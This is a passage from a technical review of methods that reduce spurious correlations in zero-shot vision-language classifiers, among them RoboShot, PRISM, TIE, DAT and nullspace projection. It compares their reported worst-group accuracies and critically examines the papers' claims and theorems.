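The theorems also simplify the method. They compute the additions from the original embedding, whereas RoboShot computes them from what the subtractions have left.

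Adila and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with one concept of each kind and four groups of 2,500 points. In two groups, the harmful component favors the wrong class and is on average as strong as the helpful one, so a classifier without the edit gets about half of those points wrong. RoboShot worked well when the noise in the directions was at most about 10 to 20% of the signal. The noise in this test has the same form as in the theorems, so the result is little evidence of how accurate a language model's answers are.

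A similar test with twelve concepts of each kind varied the number of directions. Accuracy rose until the directions covered all the harmful and helpful concepts, then levelled off. On real data, both average and worst-group accuracy rose almost linearly with the number of answers used.

### Gains and losses in worst-group accuracy

Adila and colleagues tried RoboShot on five image datasets and four text datasets, which gives 25 pairs of dataset and model. Besides CLIP, the image models include ALIGN and AltCLIP, which also embed images and text in a shared space. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with average accuracy in brackets:

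| Dataset and model | Zero-shot | RoboShot |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, CLIP ViT-B/32 | 27.9 (80.7) | 54.4 (83.0) |
| Waterbirds, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.3 (88.7) | 45.2 (79.9) |
| Waterbirds, ALIGN | 50.3 (72.0) | 41.0 (50.9) |
| Waterbirds, AltCLIP | 35.8 (90.1) | 54.8 (78.5) |
| CelebA, CLIP ViT-B/32 | 72.7 (80.1) | 80.5 (84.8) |
| CelebA, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 74.3 (80.6) | 82.6 (85.5) |
| CelebA, ALIGN | 77.2 (81.8) | 83.4 (86.3) |
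| CelebA, AltCLIP | 79.7 (82.3) | 77.2 (86.0) |

(The paper gives the average in the first row as both 82.0 and 83.0, but only 83.0 fits the gap it reports between average and worst group.)

Worst-group accuracy rose in 22 of the 25 pairs. The exceptions were ALIGN on Waterbirds and PACS, and AltCLIP on CelebA.

Adila and colleagues report an average improvement of 15.98% but do not explain how they averaged. The mean gain over zero-shot classification across the 25 pairs is 6.4 points. Their abstract mentions "several zero-shot baselines", so the 15.98% might include comparisons with prompting methods, but including all of those raises the mean gain to only 8.5 points over 45 comparisons. Dividing the total gain by the total zero-shot accuracy gives 12.9%. None of these results matches the reported figure, and 6.4 points is the better guide to what the edit adds.

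The gains on text come mostly from human labels. CivilComments and HateXplain are datasets of comments in which annotators marked mentions of groups such as women or Muslims, and Adila and colleagues built the harmful directions from those marks. The average gain was 7.9 points on these two datasets and 0.5 points on the other two text datasets, where a language model supplied the directions. Even the larger figure is uncertain, because HateXplain's worst group has only six examples according to the paper. On text, Adila and colleagues used only RoboShot's subtractions because they found it harder to tell harmful from helpful differences there.

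The image dataset CXR14 consists of chest X-rays, and the task is to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. RoboShot raised worst-group accuracy from 28.9% to 41.6% with BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on biomedical images and articles. The groups in this test are the two classes, so the gain means that errors became more evenly spread between sick and healthy patients. Average accuracy stayed close to chance, at 56.2%.

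Average accuracy for ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds drops because subtracting the background causes more errors than it corrects. Adila and colleagues measure each image's margin, which is its score for the correct class minus its score for the wrong one. Subtracting the background raises the margin when the background contradicts the class and lowers it when the background supports the class. This helps landbirds on water, but some landbirds on land are misclassified without the background cue.

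The additions are less clearly worthwhile. Of the 17 pairs of a model and an image dataset, subtraction and addition together gave the best worst-group accuracy of the three variants in nine, subtraction alone in five and addition alone in three. Adila and colleagues state that whenever the combination fails to beat zero-shot classification, one of the two steps alone does. Their figures for AltCLIP on CelebA contradict this, since subtraction alone reached 75.6% and addition alone 79.0%, compared with 79.7% for zero-shot classification.

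The additions also increased margins substantially on CelebA, perhaps because a language model can describe faces more easily than birds. But addition alone lowered worst-group accuracy for three of the four models on that dataset. Increasing a margin corrects a prediction only if it turns a negative margin positive.

### Why ALIGN got worse

On Waterbirds, the edit lowered ALIGN's worst-group accuracy by 9.3 points and its average accuracy by 21.1 points. Adila and colleagues plotted the embeddings and found that the harmful and helpful directions were indistinguishable in ALIGN's text space. Subtracting the background directions therefore also removed information about the birds, and the image embeddings collapsed. In CLIP, by contrast, the edit moved the image embeddings well away from their original positions.

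The results for the separate steps fit this explanation. Addition alone raised ALIGN's worst-group accuracy from 50.3% to 56.4%. Subtraction alone lowered it to 41.6%, and subtraction followed by addition gave 41.0%. If the two kinds of direction nearly coincide, subtraction removes almost all of the component that addition would double. The theorems don't capture this effect, both because they assume the concepts are orthogonal and because they compute the additions from the original embedding.

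ALIGN did improve on CelebA, from 77.2% to 83.4%, so the overlap seems to depend more on the words for this task than on the model as a whole. A user with no labels could compare the harmful and helpful directions before editing, though Adila and colleagues don't say how much overlap is too much.

### How much depends on the language model

Most of the results above use ChatGPT. Adila and colleagues also tried three weaker language models and concluded that RoboShot still beats zero-shot classification with them. Their figures for worst-group accuracy with CLIP ViT-B/32 do not support this:

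| Dataset | Zero-shot | ChatGPT | Flan-T5 | GPT-2 | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 27.9 | 54.4 | 32.4 | 39.9 | 36.5 |
| CelebA | 72.7 | 80.5 | 68.2 | 74.1 | 82.0 |
| PACS | 82.1 | 86.3 | 80.3 | 74.0 | 71.9 |
| VLCS | 20.5 | 33.0 | 20.5 | 26.1 | 18.2 |

VLCS has five object classes, and its groups are the four photograph collections its images come from. Of the twelve results with weaker models, six are above zero-shot, one is equal and five are below. The PACS results are below zero-shot with all three models.

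The columns differ in prompt as well as in model capability. ChatGPT received an explicit request for spurious differences, while Flan-T5 and GPT-2 had to complete fragments such as "[class] usually". GPT-2 beat Flan-T5 on three of the four datasets. Some of the variation between columns may therefore come from the wording of the prompts, or from chance in which phrases the models produced.

Even when the attribute is known, the words used to describe it matter. CLIP's embedding of "land" also contains traces of things that often appear with land, such as sky and cattle. To reduce these traces, Adila and colleagues asked a language model for many concepts related to "land" and averaged their embeddings. They did the same for colours and shapes, and the averages were slightly more similar to matching photographs than the single-word embeddings were. For "blue", the cosine similarity rose from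 0.213 to 0.229.

The effect on Waterbirds was much larger. With only "land" and "water" as harmful concepts, the single words raised worst-group accuracy from 29.6% to 31.5%, and the averaged embeddings raised it to 55.1%. The averaged embeddings also lowered average accuracy more, from 86.6% to 78.8%.

In later tests on other tasks, RoboShot reduced worst-group accuracy. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* reports a drop from 44.83% to 32.75% on COVID-19 chest X-rays with BiomedCLIP, the same model that RoboShot had improved on CXR14. On FMoW, which has 62 classes of satellite images, worst-group accuracy fell from 18.06% to 10.88%. The paper attributes the losses to reliance on language-model cues and to distortion from linear projections. It proposes a rival method, so its version of RoboShot may not be the best possible one. Its RoboShot figures for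 Waterbirds with ResNet-50 are also inconsistent, because the stated gap is not the difference between the stated accuracies. *SAGE* (2025) also reports higher worst-group accuracy for its own method than for RoboShot.

### Learning the projection from unlabelled images

RoboShot computes its edit directly from the proposed directions. For users who have unlabelled images from the task, Adila and colleagues also offer label-free adaptation (LFA), which keeps the encoders frozen and trains a projection matrix by gradient descent for up to 300 passes through those images.

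Adila and colleagues tried nine combinations of learning rate and batch size for CelebA and twelve for each other dataset, and chose the model by its performance on labelled validation images. They say 100 such images can be enough, but blond men make up only 1% of CelebA, so a random sample of 100 would contain about one. Such a sample can help choose a model with good average accuracy but can hardly measure accuracy on the worst group.

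### Learning the projection from generated scenes

PRISM, the 2025 method of Molahasani and colleagues, also trains a matrix, but only on text. A language model first lists attributes that might mislead CLIP on the given classes. It then writes scene descriptions with slots for a class and an attribute, so that each class can appear with each attribute. For Waterbirds, this gives equal numbers of descriptions of waterbirds in forests and waterbirds on lakes.

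The text encoder turns the descriptions into vectors, and gradient descent looks for a matrix P that lowers the following loss, written here without its constant factor:

$$L(P) = \sum_{\substack{\text{same class,}\\ \text{different attribute}}} \bigl(1 - \langle Pt,\, Pt' \rangle\bigr) \;+ \sum_{\substack{\text{same attribute,}\\ \text{different class}}} \max\bigl(0,\; \langle Pt,\, Pt' \rangle - m\bigr)$$

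Here t and t′ are the vectors of two descriptions, and the angle brackets stand for their similarity. The first sum pulls "waterbird in a forest" towards "waterbird on a lake". The calibrated projection of Chuang and colleagues has a similar term for its sentence pairs. The second sum is new and penalises pairs such as "waterbird in a forest" and "landbird in a forest" if their similarity exceeds a margin m. Without it, P could make the first sum zero by sending every description to the same point, which would make classification impossible. With m = 0.6, two such descriptions at the same point have a similarity of 1 and a penalty of 0.4.

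After training, Molahasani and colleagues multiply the image embeddings and the class embeddings by P and classify as usual. They call P a projection, but the loss doesn't require P to delete any direction completely.

Because P is trained only on text, the method assumes that CLIP has the same bias in text and images. Molahasani and colleagues checked this by having CLIP classify written scenes of birds. Accuracy was 100% and 96.8% on the two groups whose background matched the bird, and 33.1% and 41.9% on the other two. For photographs, it was 99.0% and 59.8% on the matching groups, and 87.6% and 38.3% on the others. A mismatched background lowers accuracy in both cases, but with photographs CLIP also makes errors that the background can't explain, and it does worst on a different group.

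PRISM-mini is a version of PRISM that needs no training. It computes the plain projection P₀ of Chuang and colleagues from the language model's list of attributes, so it differs from their method mainly in using a language model to write the prompts.

These are the results that Molahasani and colleagues report for worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. The figures for the calibrated projection are those of Chuang and colleagues:

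| Encoder and dataset | Zero-shot | Calibrated projection | PRISM-mini | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 38.3 (92.8) | 74.0 (78.7) | 62.0 (91.7) | 70.2 (91.9) |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 75.8 (82.4) | 82.2 (84.4) | 70.3 (79.2) | 83.3 (89.0) |
| ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | 36.4 (89.3) | 68.8 (84.5) | 69.5 (92.6) | 84.2 (93.6) |
| ViT-L/14, CelebA | 72.8 (87.6) | 76.1 (86.2) | 82.6 (84.4) | 84.0 (86.9) |

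PRISM beats zero-shot classification in all four rows, by up to 47.8 points, while average accuracy falls by less than a point or rises. PRISM does much better than the calibrated projection with ViT-L/14, about the same with ResNet-50 on CelebA, and worse with ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. On CelebA with ViT-L/14, PRISM-mini and RoboShot both reach 82.6%, and PRISM, which trains P, scores only 1.4 points higher. PRISM-mini is less dependable than PRISM and does worse than zero-shot classification in one row.

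The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the papers start from different zero-shot results. For ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, Molahasani and colleagues measured 36.4%, Adila and colleagues 27.3% and Chuang and colleagues 45.3%. RoboShot's 45.2% is a gain of 17.9 points over its own baseline, but Molahasani and colleagues credit it with only 8.8. Molahasani and colleagues also give 45.3% for plain projection, the same figure Chuang and colleagues reported without projection, so it may be a copying error.

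PRISM depends on the language model at least as much as RoboShot does. On CelebA with ViT-L/14, zero-shot classification has a worst-group accuracy of 72.8%. PRISM raised this to 84.0% with GPT-4o, 81.6% with GPT-4o mini and 77.9% with o1, but lowered it to 68.3% with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 and 58.9% with Llama 3.2. Molahasani and colleagues recommend a more capable language model, but o1, which OpenAI built for harder reasoning problems, did worse here than the small GPT-4o mini.

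Molahasani and colleagues call PRISM "data-free", and training P needs no images. But tuning the hyperparameters requires labelled images, as it does for the calibrated projection. They found that m = 0.6 gave the highest worst-group accuracy on both datasets and that too many scene descriptions were as unhelpful as too few. They used a learning rate of 0.1 for Waterbirds and 0.01 for CelebA.

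## Shifting embeddings and correcting similarity scores

The edits described so far remove or shrink certain directions in every embedding they change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models* (Lu, Chai and Wang, 2025) argues that this distorts the distribution of image embeddings and makes it less diverse. After a projection, every image's component along the removed direction is zero. If that direction is slightly wrong and includes some information about birds, the differences between birds along it disappear too.

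Their alternative, TIE (text prompt based image embedding translation), moves the embeddings of all images with the same background by the same vector, so the distances among those embeddings don't change.

### How TIE moves an image

The text encoder turns a sentence such as "a photo with a water background" into a vector, and TIE scales it to length 1. Call the result vₐ, where a is the attribute value, here water. The step size λₐ is the average component along vₐ of the images with that background. Each of those images, with embedding h, then moves to a new position:

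$$h \leftarrow h - \lambda_a v_a, \qquad \lambda_a = \mathbb{E}\bigl[h^\top v_a\bigr]$$

A projection would subtract the image's own component, (hᵀvₐ)vₐ, and TIE differs only in subtracting the average component. An image with an above-average water component therefore keeps some of it, and an image with a below-average one ends up with a negative amount.

TIE requires the background of every test image to be known, because it shifts the embeddings of images with land and water backgrounds by different vectors. RoboShot and the text-side projections don't require this.

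### A separate threshold for each background

Let c₁ be the class embedding for waterbirds and c₀ the one for landbirds. Zero-shot classification predicts a waterbird when hᵀ(c₁ − c₀) is positive. Adding a vector t to the image embedding changes this score difference to

$$(h + t)^\top (c_1 - c_0) = h^\top (c_1 - c_0) + t^\top (c_1 - c_0)$$

The last term is the same for every image that receives the shift. The edited classifier therefore predicts a waterbird when the original score difference exceeds −tᵀ(c₁ − c₀). In TIE, t is −λₐvₐ, so the threshold for background a is λₐvₐᵀ(c₁ − c₀). With two classes and two backgrounds, the edit is equivalent to setting two thresholds, one for each background.

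In the two-axis example from the previous section, the landbird over water is at (0.7, 0.3), with water on the first axis, and the class embeddings are (0.4, −0.6) for waterbird and (−0.4, 0.6) for landbird. The image's score difference is 0.20 in favor of waterbird, so it is misclassified. Suppose TIE has the exact water direction and photographs with water backgrounds have an average water component of 0.6. The threshold for these photographs is then 0.48, and the prediction changes to landbird because 0.20 is below it.

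The shift can also introduce errors. A waterbird on a small pond, at (0.2, −0.2), has a score difference of 0.40. Zero-shot classification labels it correctly, but TIE does not because 0.40 is below the threshold. An exact projection would delete the 0.2 and still predict a waterbird.

A translation also can't change the score ranking of images that share a background. If some landbirds on water score higher for "waterbird" than some waterbirds on water, no threshold will separate the two classes on that background. A projection can change the ranking because it changes how much each direction counts towards the score.

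### What the theory establishes

Lu and colleagues derive TIE from a simple statistical model. An embedding has one background coordinate with mean a, one class coordinate with mean y, and noise in the remaining coordinates. Both a and y are either 1 or −1, and all coordinates are Gaussian. The classifier scores an embedding with a fixed vector w and predicts y = 1 if the score is positive. For a group with mean μ and covariance Σ, its accuracy when y = 1 is

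$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w^\top \mu}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When y = −1, the fraction changes sign. A translation changes only μ, while a projection changes Σ as well.

They then look for the shift that maximizes the sum of the group accuracies. For each background, the best shift places the threshold halfway between the mean scores of the two classes. Their Theorem 1 gives the shift as (−a, 0, …, 0), which cancels the average background.

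That solution isn't unique, because the shift affects accuracy only through its dot product with w. Moving images along the class coordinate by a suitable amount would give the same predictions. So for two classes, the theorem determines the threshold but not the direction of the shift. With many classes, there is more reason to shift along the background direction, because doing so corrects every pair of classes at once.

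The model also allows a comparison with projection. Suppose the classifier gives the class coordinate twice the weight of the background, and every coordinate has variance 1. Without an edit, worst-group accuracy is 67.3%. Working from the general formula above gives these results for different errors in the estimated background direction:

| Error in direction | Projection | Translation |
|---|---|---|
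| None | 84.1% | 81.4% |
| 11 degrees | 78.4% | 77.0% |
| 27 degrees | 67.3% | 73.4% |

Projection is better up to an error of about 16 degrees, and translation is better beyond that, at least over this range. Lu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, that RoboShot wins only when the background direction is nearly perfect. (Their own formula for RoboShot seems to contain a slip. With a perfect direction, it makes accuracy grow with the classifier's weight on the class coordinate, but that weight can only rescale the score once the background is gone.)

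They also compared TIE and RoboShot on Waterbirds, first with 36 pairs of land and water prompts and then with 225 combinations that used two prompts for each background. TIE did much better and depended less on the wording of the prompts. But both the theory and this test give TIE the true background of every image, so part of its lead comes from that extra information rather than from translating embeddings instead of projecting them.

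The step size λₐ is also an approximation. In theory, it should give each class equal weight, which would require class labels. Lu and colleagues pool the classes instead, because they found no significant difference in the average component along vₐ between landbirds and waterbirds on the same background (p = 0.78 and 0.40 for two CLIP encoders). A high p-value doesn't prove that the averages are equal. Their test of different step sizes on Waterbirds is more convincing, since their estimate gave close to the best achievable worst-group accuracy.

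### Guessing the background

TIE* removes the need for background labels. It uses CLIP to predict each image's background by comparing the image with the two background sentences, then applies the shift for that background.

A wrong guess moves the image's embedding in the wrong direction. If CLIP guesses that the landbird over water in the example is on land, the image's score difference rises from 0.20 to 0.68, and the wrong prediction becomes more confident. Lu and colleagues report that most of TIE*'s failures come from wrong guesses and that worst-group accuracy rises almost linearly with the accuracy of the guesses.

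The wording of the background prompts matters more for TIE* than for TIE. With CLIP ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds, TIE* reached 61.2% with "a photo with a water background" and "a photo with a land background", 56.1% with the attribute names alone, and 67.6% with "A photo with a spurious feature" before each name. TIE stayed between 69.6% and 71.4%. With ViT-L/14, replacing "water" and "land" with the vaguer "fluid" and "ground" lowered TIE* from 61.6% to 54.0%.

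A small labelled set can improve the guesses. Lu and colleagues trained a small image network, ResNet-18, to recognize backgrounds. With 1,000 labelled examples, the resulting shifts worked nearly as well as those based on true labels. The user still needs only concept labels for these examples, not bird labels.

Neither version can correct for a feature that nobody has named. In one Waterbirds image with a prominent watermark, the prompt "A photo with a watermark" redirected the model's attention to the bird, but the prompt about a water background did not.

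### The uneven shape of CLIP's embedding space

TIE corrects an image's embedding but still scores the image by its similarity to the class embeddings. Other researchers use the geometry of the embeddings to question that score. In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2024) examined the 512-dimensional embeddings that CLIP ViT-B/32 produces for MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. They studied the embeddings before CLIP scales them to length 1, since scaling hides part of the structure.

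Image and caption embeddings occupy separate regions, which is known as the modality gap. A linear classifier can perfectly separate the two using only two of the 512 coordinates. Each region is a thin shell around its own mean. The distance from an image embedding to the image mean averages 7.59, with a variance of only 0.19. The shells are stretched into ellipsoids, and neither is centred on the origin.

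Within a shell, embeddings of common subjects tend to point in roughly the same direction as the mean, while those of rarer subjects point further away. To measure this, Levi and Gilboa define an item's conformity as its average cosine similarity to all other items of its kind. On MS-COCO, conformity correlates almost perfectly (0.9998) with similarity to the mean.

They attribute this to how CLIP is trained. In a large batch, a photograph of a common subject often fits several captions, but the training objective counts only one as correct. Placing common subjects near the mean direction makes their similarities less sharp, which reduces the penalty for these false mismatches. To test this, they moved all the image embeddings towards or away from the origin. The loss was lowest near the original position. Moving the embeddings towards the origin helped the pairs that CLIP already matched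 correctly and hurt the others.

In a classifier, therefore, an image's similarity to a prompt depends partly on where both vectors lie relative to the means. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* tests an obvious remedy, subtracting the mean, on Waterbirds. With ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9% to 53.7%, but average accuracy fell from 83.7% to 75.9%. Apart from changing vector lengths, subtracting the mean is equivalent to setting one new threshold for all images, whatever their background. Whitening, which also makes the spread equal in all directions, left average accuracy at about 52%, close to chance for two classes.

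### Scoring images by how typical they are

Density-Aware Translation (DAT), the method that paper proposes, corrects the similarity scores without changing the embeddings. It does this because two images can be equally similar to a prompt even when only one is typical of the group the prompt describes. The paper illustrates this with the Kent distribution, which describes points on a sphere that cluster around an axis but spread further in some directions than in others. Cosine similarity to the axis accounts for the clustering but not the uneven spread.

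The paper also suggests that waterbirds on water lie near the centre of the space because they are more common than waterbirds on land. This is less certain, because Levi and Gilboa explain the geometry by CLIP's own training, and the people who built the Waterbirds dataset chose its proportions artificially.

DAT measures how typical an image is by comparing it with reference images from each group. It uses 56 per group for Waterbirds, 128 for CelebA, 40 for the COVID-19 X-rays and 50 for the satellite images in FMoW. DAT picks them one at a time, keeping their running average as close as possible to the group's mean, which favors typical examples. For waterbirds on land, it uses all 56 training images in the group.

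For a test embedding z and a group with class y and attribute a, DAT finds the k nearest reference images, usually with k = 10. Write dₖ(z) for the distance from z to the k-th nearest of them, and dₖ(o) for the same distance measured from a neighbor o. The density measure is

$$D_{y,a}(z) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \,\in\, \mathrm{NN}_k(z)} \frac{d_k(z)}{d_k(o)}$$

This is the simplified local outlier factor (SLOF). It is near 1 if z is about as close to the reference images as they are to one another, and larger if z lies outside the cluster, where density is low.

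DAT then takes the similarity s between the image and a group prompt, such as "a photo of a waterbird in land", and divides it by a power of D:

$$\tilde{s}_{y,a} = \frac{s_{y,a}}{(D_{y,a} + \varepsilon)^{\lambda}}$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The exponent λ, unrelated to TIE's step size, is 1 for CelebA and 10 for the other datasets.

DAT also gives each class an average score. For an attribute with M values, this is the mean of the class's M corrected group scores and its uncorrected similarity to the plain class prompt. DAT then predicts the class with the highest single score, whether that is a group score or an average.

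Here is an invented example of a waterbird on land, with λ = 10:

| Group prompt | Similarity | D | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 0.24 | 1.02 | 0.197 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.062 |
| Landbird on land | 0.27 | 1.10 | 0.104 |
| Landbird on water | 0.24 | 1.20 | 0.039 |

Suppose the similarity to the plain class prompt is 0.24 for waterbird and 0.26 for landbird, so zero-shot classification predicts landbird. The class averages are 0.166 for waterbird and 0.134 for landbird. The highest score is 0.197, so DAT predicts waterbird. With λ = 1, DAT would still predict landbird.

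When an image doesn't resemble any group's reference images, all its corrected scores are small. The uncorrected class similarity then dominates the averages, so the method works much like ordinary zero-shot classification.

With an exponent of 10, a 1% difference in D changes the score by about 10%, which can outweigh the difference between similarities of 0.25 and 0.23. On Waterbirds, DAT may therefore depend mostly on which labelled images lie nearby and only slightly on the text. Consistent with this, averaging several descriptions of each background changed DAT's worst-group accuracy by at most 0.3 points. Classifying by D alone would test this directly, but the paper's ablations don't include it.

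### The assumption behind DAT's theorem

The theoretical case for DAT depends on an assumption that links D to the probability density p of a group's embeddings:

$$\log D_{y,a}(z) = -\alpha \log p_{y,a}(z) + \eta + \epsilon_{y,a}(z), \qquad |\epsilon_{y,a}(z)| \le c$$

Here α is positive, η is a constant and the error ε never exceeds c. Let w be the text embedding of the group prompt and τ a factor that scales the similarity. The theorem concerns a score in which −λ log D is added to the scaled similarity, and under the assumption this equals

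$$\tau\, w^\top z + \alpha\lambda \log p_{y,a}(z) + \text{a bounded remainder}$$

If all groups are equally likely, the best possible classifier, the Bayes classifier, picks the group with the highest log p. The paper calls DAT "Bayes-aligned" because its score contains that term. But the proof guarantees the same ranking as the Bayes classifier only when the difference in the density term is larger than the difference in text similarity plus the remainders, which means the text no longer affects the outcome.

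The theorem also applies to a simplified version of DAT. DAT divides the similarity s by a power of D, so taking logarithms would give log s, whereas the theorem uses a multiple of s. The theorem leaves out the class averages too.

The assumption is doubtful for SLOF, which compares the density around z with the density around its neighbors. Inside an evenly filled region, the ratio of the two is about 1 whether the region is crowded or sparse. The distance to the k-th neighbor measures density more directly, but its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with ViT-B/32 was at most 71.5%, compared with 75.1% for SLOF. So DAT's results probably depend less on estimating log p than the theorem implies.

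### TIE, DAT and RoboShot compared

The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, with average accuracy in brackets. *Density-Aware Translation* mostly reprints Lu and colleagues' figures for the other methods, so each row starts from the same zero-shot result. RoboShot's figures for ResNet-50 on Waterbirds come directly from Lu and colleagues, because the reprinted ones are inconsistent with each other. The COVID-19 results use BiomedCLIP, and the FMoW results use ViT-L/14.

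| Dataset and encoder | Zero-shot | RoboShot | TIE | TIE* | DAT | DAT* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 41.4 (68.5) | 54.4 (71.9) | 71.4 (79.8) | 61.2 (76.9) | 75.1 (80.4) | 64.0 (82.3) |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 31.9 (83.7) | 45.2 (64.4) | 78.8 (84.1) | 61.6 (79.0) | 83.3 (89.6) | 79.8 (87.9) |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 35.4 (80.6) | 26.6 (69.1) | 53.0 (83.6) | 34.1 (81.2) | 75.1 (83.8) | 63.7 (82.7) |
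| CelebA, ViT-B/32 | 78.9 (84.3) | 80.5 (84.8) | 82.6 (85.1) | 82.6 (85.1) | 78.5 (87.1) | 78.5 (87.1) |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 73.4 (81.2) | 82.6 (85.5) | 84.6 (86.2) | 82.0 (84.3) | 84.9 (86.5) | 84.9 (86.5) |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 69.7 (81.6) | 74.0 (80.9) | 75.3 (81.7) | 75.3 (81.7) | 80.8 (87.1) | 78.5 (88.3) |
| COVID-19 | 44.8 (61.8) | 32.8 (53.1) | 52.2 (62.5) | 50.2 (61.1) | 65.2 (75.7) | 72.4 (74.3) |
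| FMoW | 18.1 (26.0) | 10.9 (19.8) | 20.2 (26.6) | 19.8 (26.7) | 27.8 (31.2) | 18.6 (29.6) |

Comparing TIE* with RoboShot best isolates the choice between translation and projection, since neither method is given the backgrounds of the test images. TIE* had higher worst-group accuracy in seven of eight rows. It also scored 61.1% to RoboShot's 53.3% on ISIC, a set of skin-lesion photographs in which coloured patches occur with benign lesions. TIE* again did better with ALIGN on Waterbirds, where RoboShot had made the model worse.

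But projection can still outperform TIE*. With ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, the calibrated projection of Chuang and colleagues reaches 64.8%, while TIE* falls slightly below zero-shot classification. Lu and colleagues suggest that the background directions in text and image space match poorly for this encoder. They attribute the occasional success of text-only edits to randomness but don't test this.

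True labels help a lot on Waterbirds, where TIE beats TIE* by 10 to 19 points. On CelebA, the two methods perform nearly equally, probably because CLIP recognizes gender more reliably than it recognizes the background behind a bird.

DAT beats TIE in seven rows, by 22 points with ResNet-50 on Waterbirds but by only 0.3 with ViT-L/14 on CelebA. In the remaining row, CelebA with ViT-B/32, DAT's worst-group accuracy is slightly below that of zero-shot classification. DAT*, which guesses attributes, is less consistent. It does 7 points better than DAT on COVID-19, despite having less information, but 9 points worse on FMoW, where it barely improves on zero-shot classification.

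### Is DAT zero-shot?

DAT can be used without knowing the attribute of a test image, which is an advantage over TIE. It does need reference images, which come from the training splits of Waterbirds, COVID-19 and FMoW and the validation split of CelebA. In the standard version, each reference image has a class label and an attribute label.

DAT* replaces the attribute labels with CLIP's predictions, but it still sorts the reference images by their true class, so it needs task labels.

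*Density-Aware Translation* (DAT) defends calling its method "zero-shot" because the method never trains on the target data. It uses the reference images only to estimate the geometry of each group, without changing any model parameters. The paper also points out that competing methods use task data too. TIE, for example, uses the whole training split, while DAT keeps only a small, fixed set of examples. Assigning 15% of the reference images to the wrong group barely changed DAT's results on Waterbirds.

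DAT doesn't change the model's weights, but that isn't enough to make it zero-shot. A nearest-neighbor classifier doesn't change any weights either, and nobody would call it zero-shot if it used labelled examples of the classes it predicts. On Waterbirds, DAT stores 224 labelled images, balanced across the four groups. On FMoW, which has 62 classes and five regions, the stated setting allows up to 15,500. Selecting these images can take even more labels, because the procedure first computes each group's mean from all the available images in that group.

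TIE's use of the training split is a weaker precedent for DAT than it appears, because TIE needs background labels, or guesses at them, to compute its step sizes, but not bird labels. It would be fairer to compare DAT with methods that learn from a few labelled examples, such as DFR, which needs a similar balanced set. DAT's results are relevant to users who have such a set, but are little guide to what users with only class names can expect.

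### Subtracting text components from visual embeddings

The gap between images and text matters differently in models that write about images. These models pass an image through a vision encoder and a small connecting network, the projector, into a language model. In *When Language Overwrites Vision*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that these models push visual embeddings too close to text embeddings. Patterns from language then override details of the image, they say, and the model hallucinates, or describes objects that aren't there.

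Their edit starts from the embeddings of caption text. It computes their mean m and their leading principal components k₁, …, k_K, the directions in which they vary most. Each visual embedding v then becomes

$$v' = v - \sum_{i=1}^{K} \bigl((v - m)^\top k_i\bigr)\, k_i$$

The amount the formula subtracts depends on the embedding, so the edit is a projection after centring rather than a translation like TIE's. Afterwards, every visual embedding has the same component along kᵢ as the average text embedding, mᵀkᵢ. The edit thus removes the variation along these directions without moving the visual embeddings away from text.

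Saini and colleagues offer some evidence that the removed components obscure visual information. The leading components were nearly the same for different caption datasets, so they seem to reflect language in general. Linear classifiers also recognized 80 kinds of object more accurately from the edited embeddings than from the originals, throughout the language model's layers. In photographs of dining tables without objects often found with them, such as cups, the edit reduced hallucinations of the missing objects by more than half on average.

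They measured the overall effect on two open models with 7 billion parameters each:

| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL, before and after | LLaVA-1.5, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Captions with a hallucinated object | 35.2% → 29.8% | 52.8% → 45.6% |
| Mentioned objects that are hallucinated | 10.4% → 8.2% | 15.8% → 13.0% |
| Real objects mentioned | 67.1% → 67.5% | 77.9% → 75.1% |
| Score on POPE (yes/no questions about objects) | 87.3 → 88.4 | 82.8 → 83.8 |

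Qwen made fewer false claims and still mentioned as many real objects. LLaVA's reduction may come partly from mentioning fewer objects altogether. The edit does only slightly better than other methods that need no training. On LLaVA, for example, 46.4% of captions contain a hallucinated object with VISTA, less than a percentage point more than with this edit.

The edit requires only a collection of captions and no image labels, and Saini and colleagues report that it adds no computational overhead. They caution that a linear subspace may not isolate the language bias when inputs differ greatly from the training data.

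## What removing a direction guarantees and what it destroys

Most of the edits described so far take their directions from text, and none is guaranteed to remove the unwanted attribute. Linear concept erasure instead uses embeddings that people have labelled for a concept, such as gender or background, to find a transformation after which no linear classifier can predict the concept. This narrower problem has an exact solution, but applying it has side effects, which are worst when the concept is correlated with the class, as in Waterbirds.

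### Iterative nullspace projection

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The method first trains a linear classifier to predict the concept. It then subtracts from every embedding its component along the classifier's weight vector w, just as the plain projection does with the direction of a single prompt. The resulting embeddings lie in the null space of w, the set of vectors with no component along w.

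That classifier is now useless, but a new one trained on the projected embeddings may still beat guessing, because several directions can each carry part of the concept. INLP therefore removes the new classifier's direction too, and repeats this until linear classifiers do no better than chance. For a concept with two values, each round removes one dimension.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word vectors, using the 7,500 most male-biased words, the 7,500 most female-biased words and 7,500 neutral ones. Before INLP, a linear classifier could tell male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of INLP, accuracy was 49.3%.

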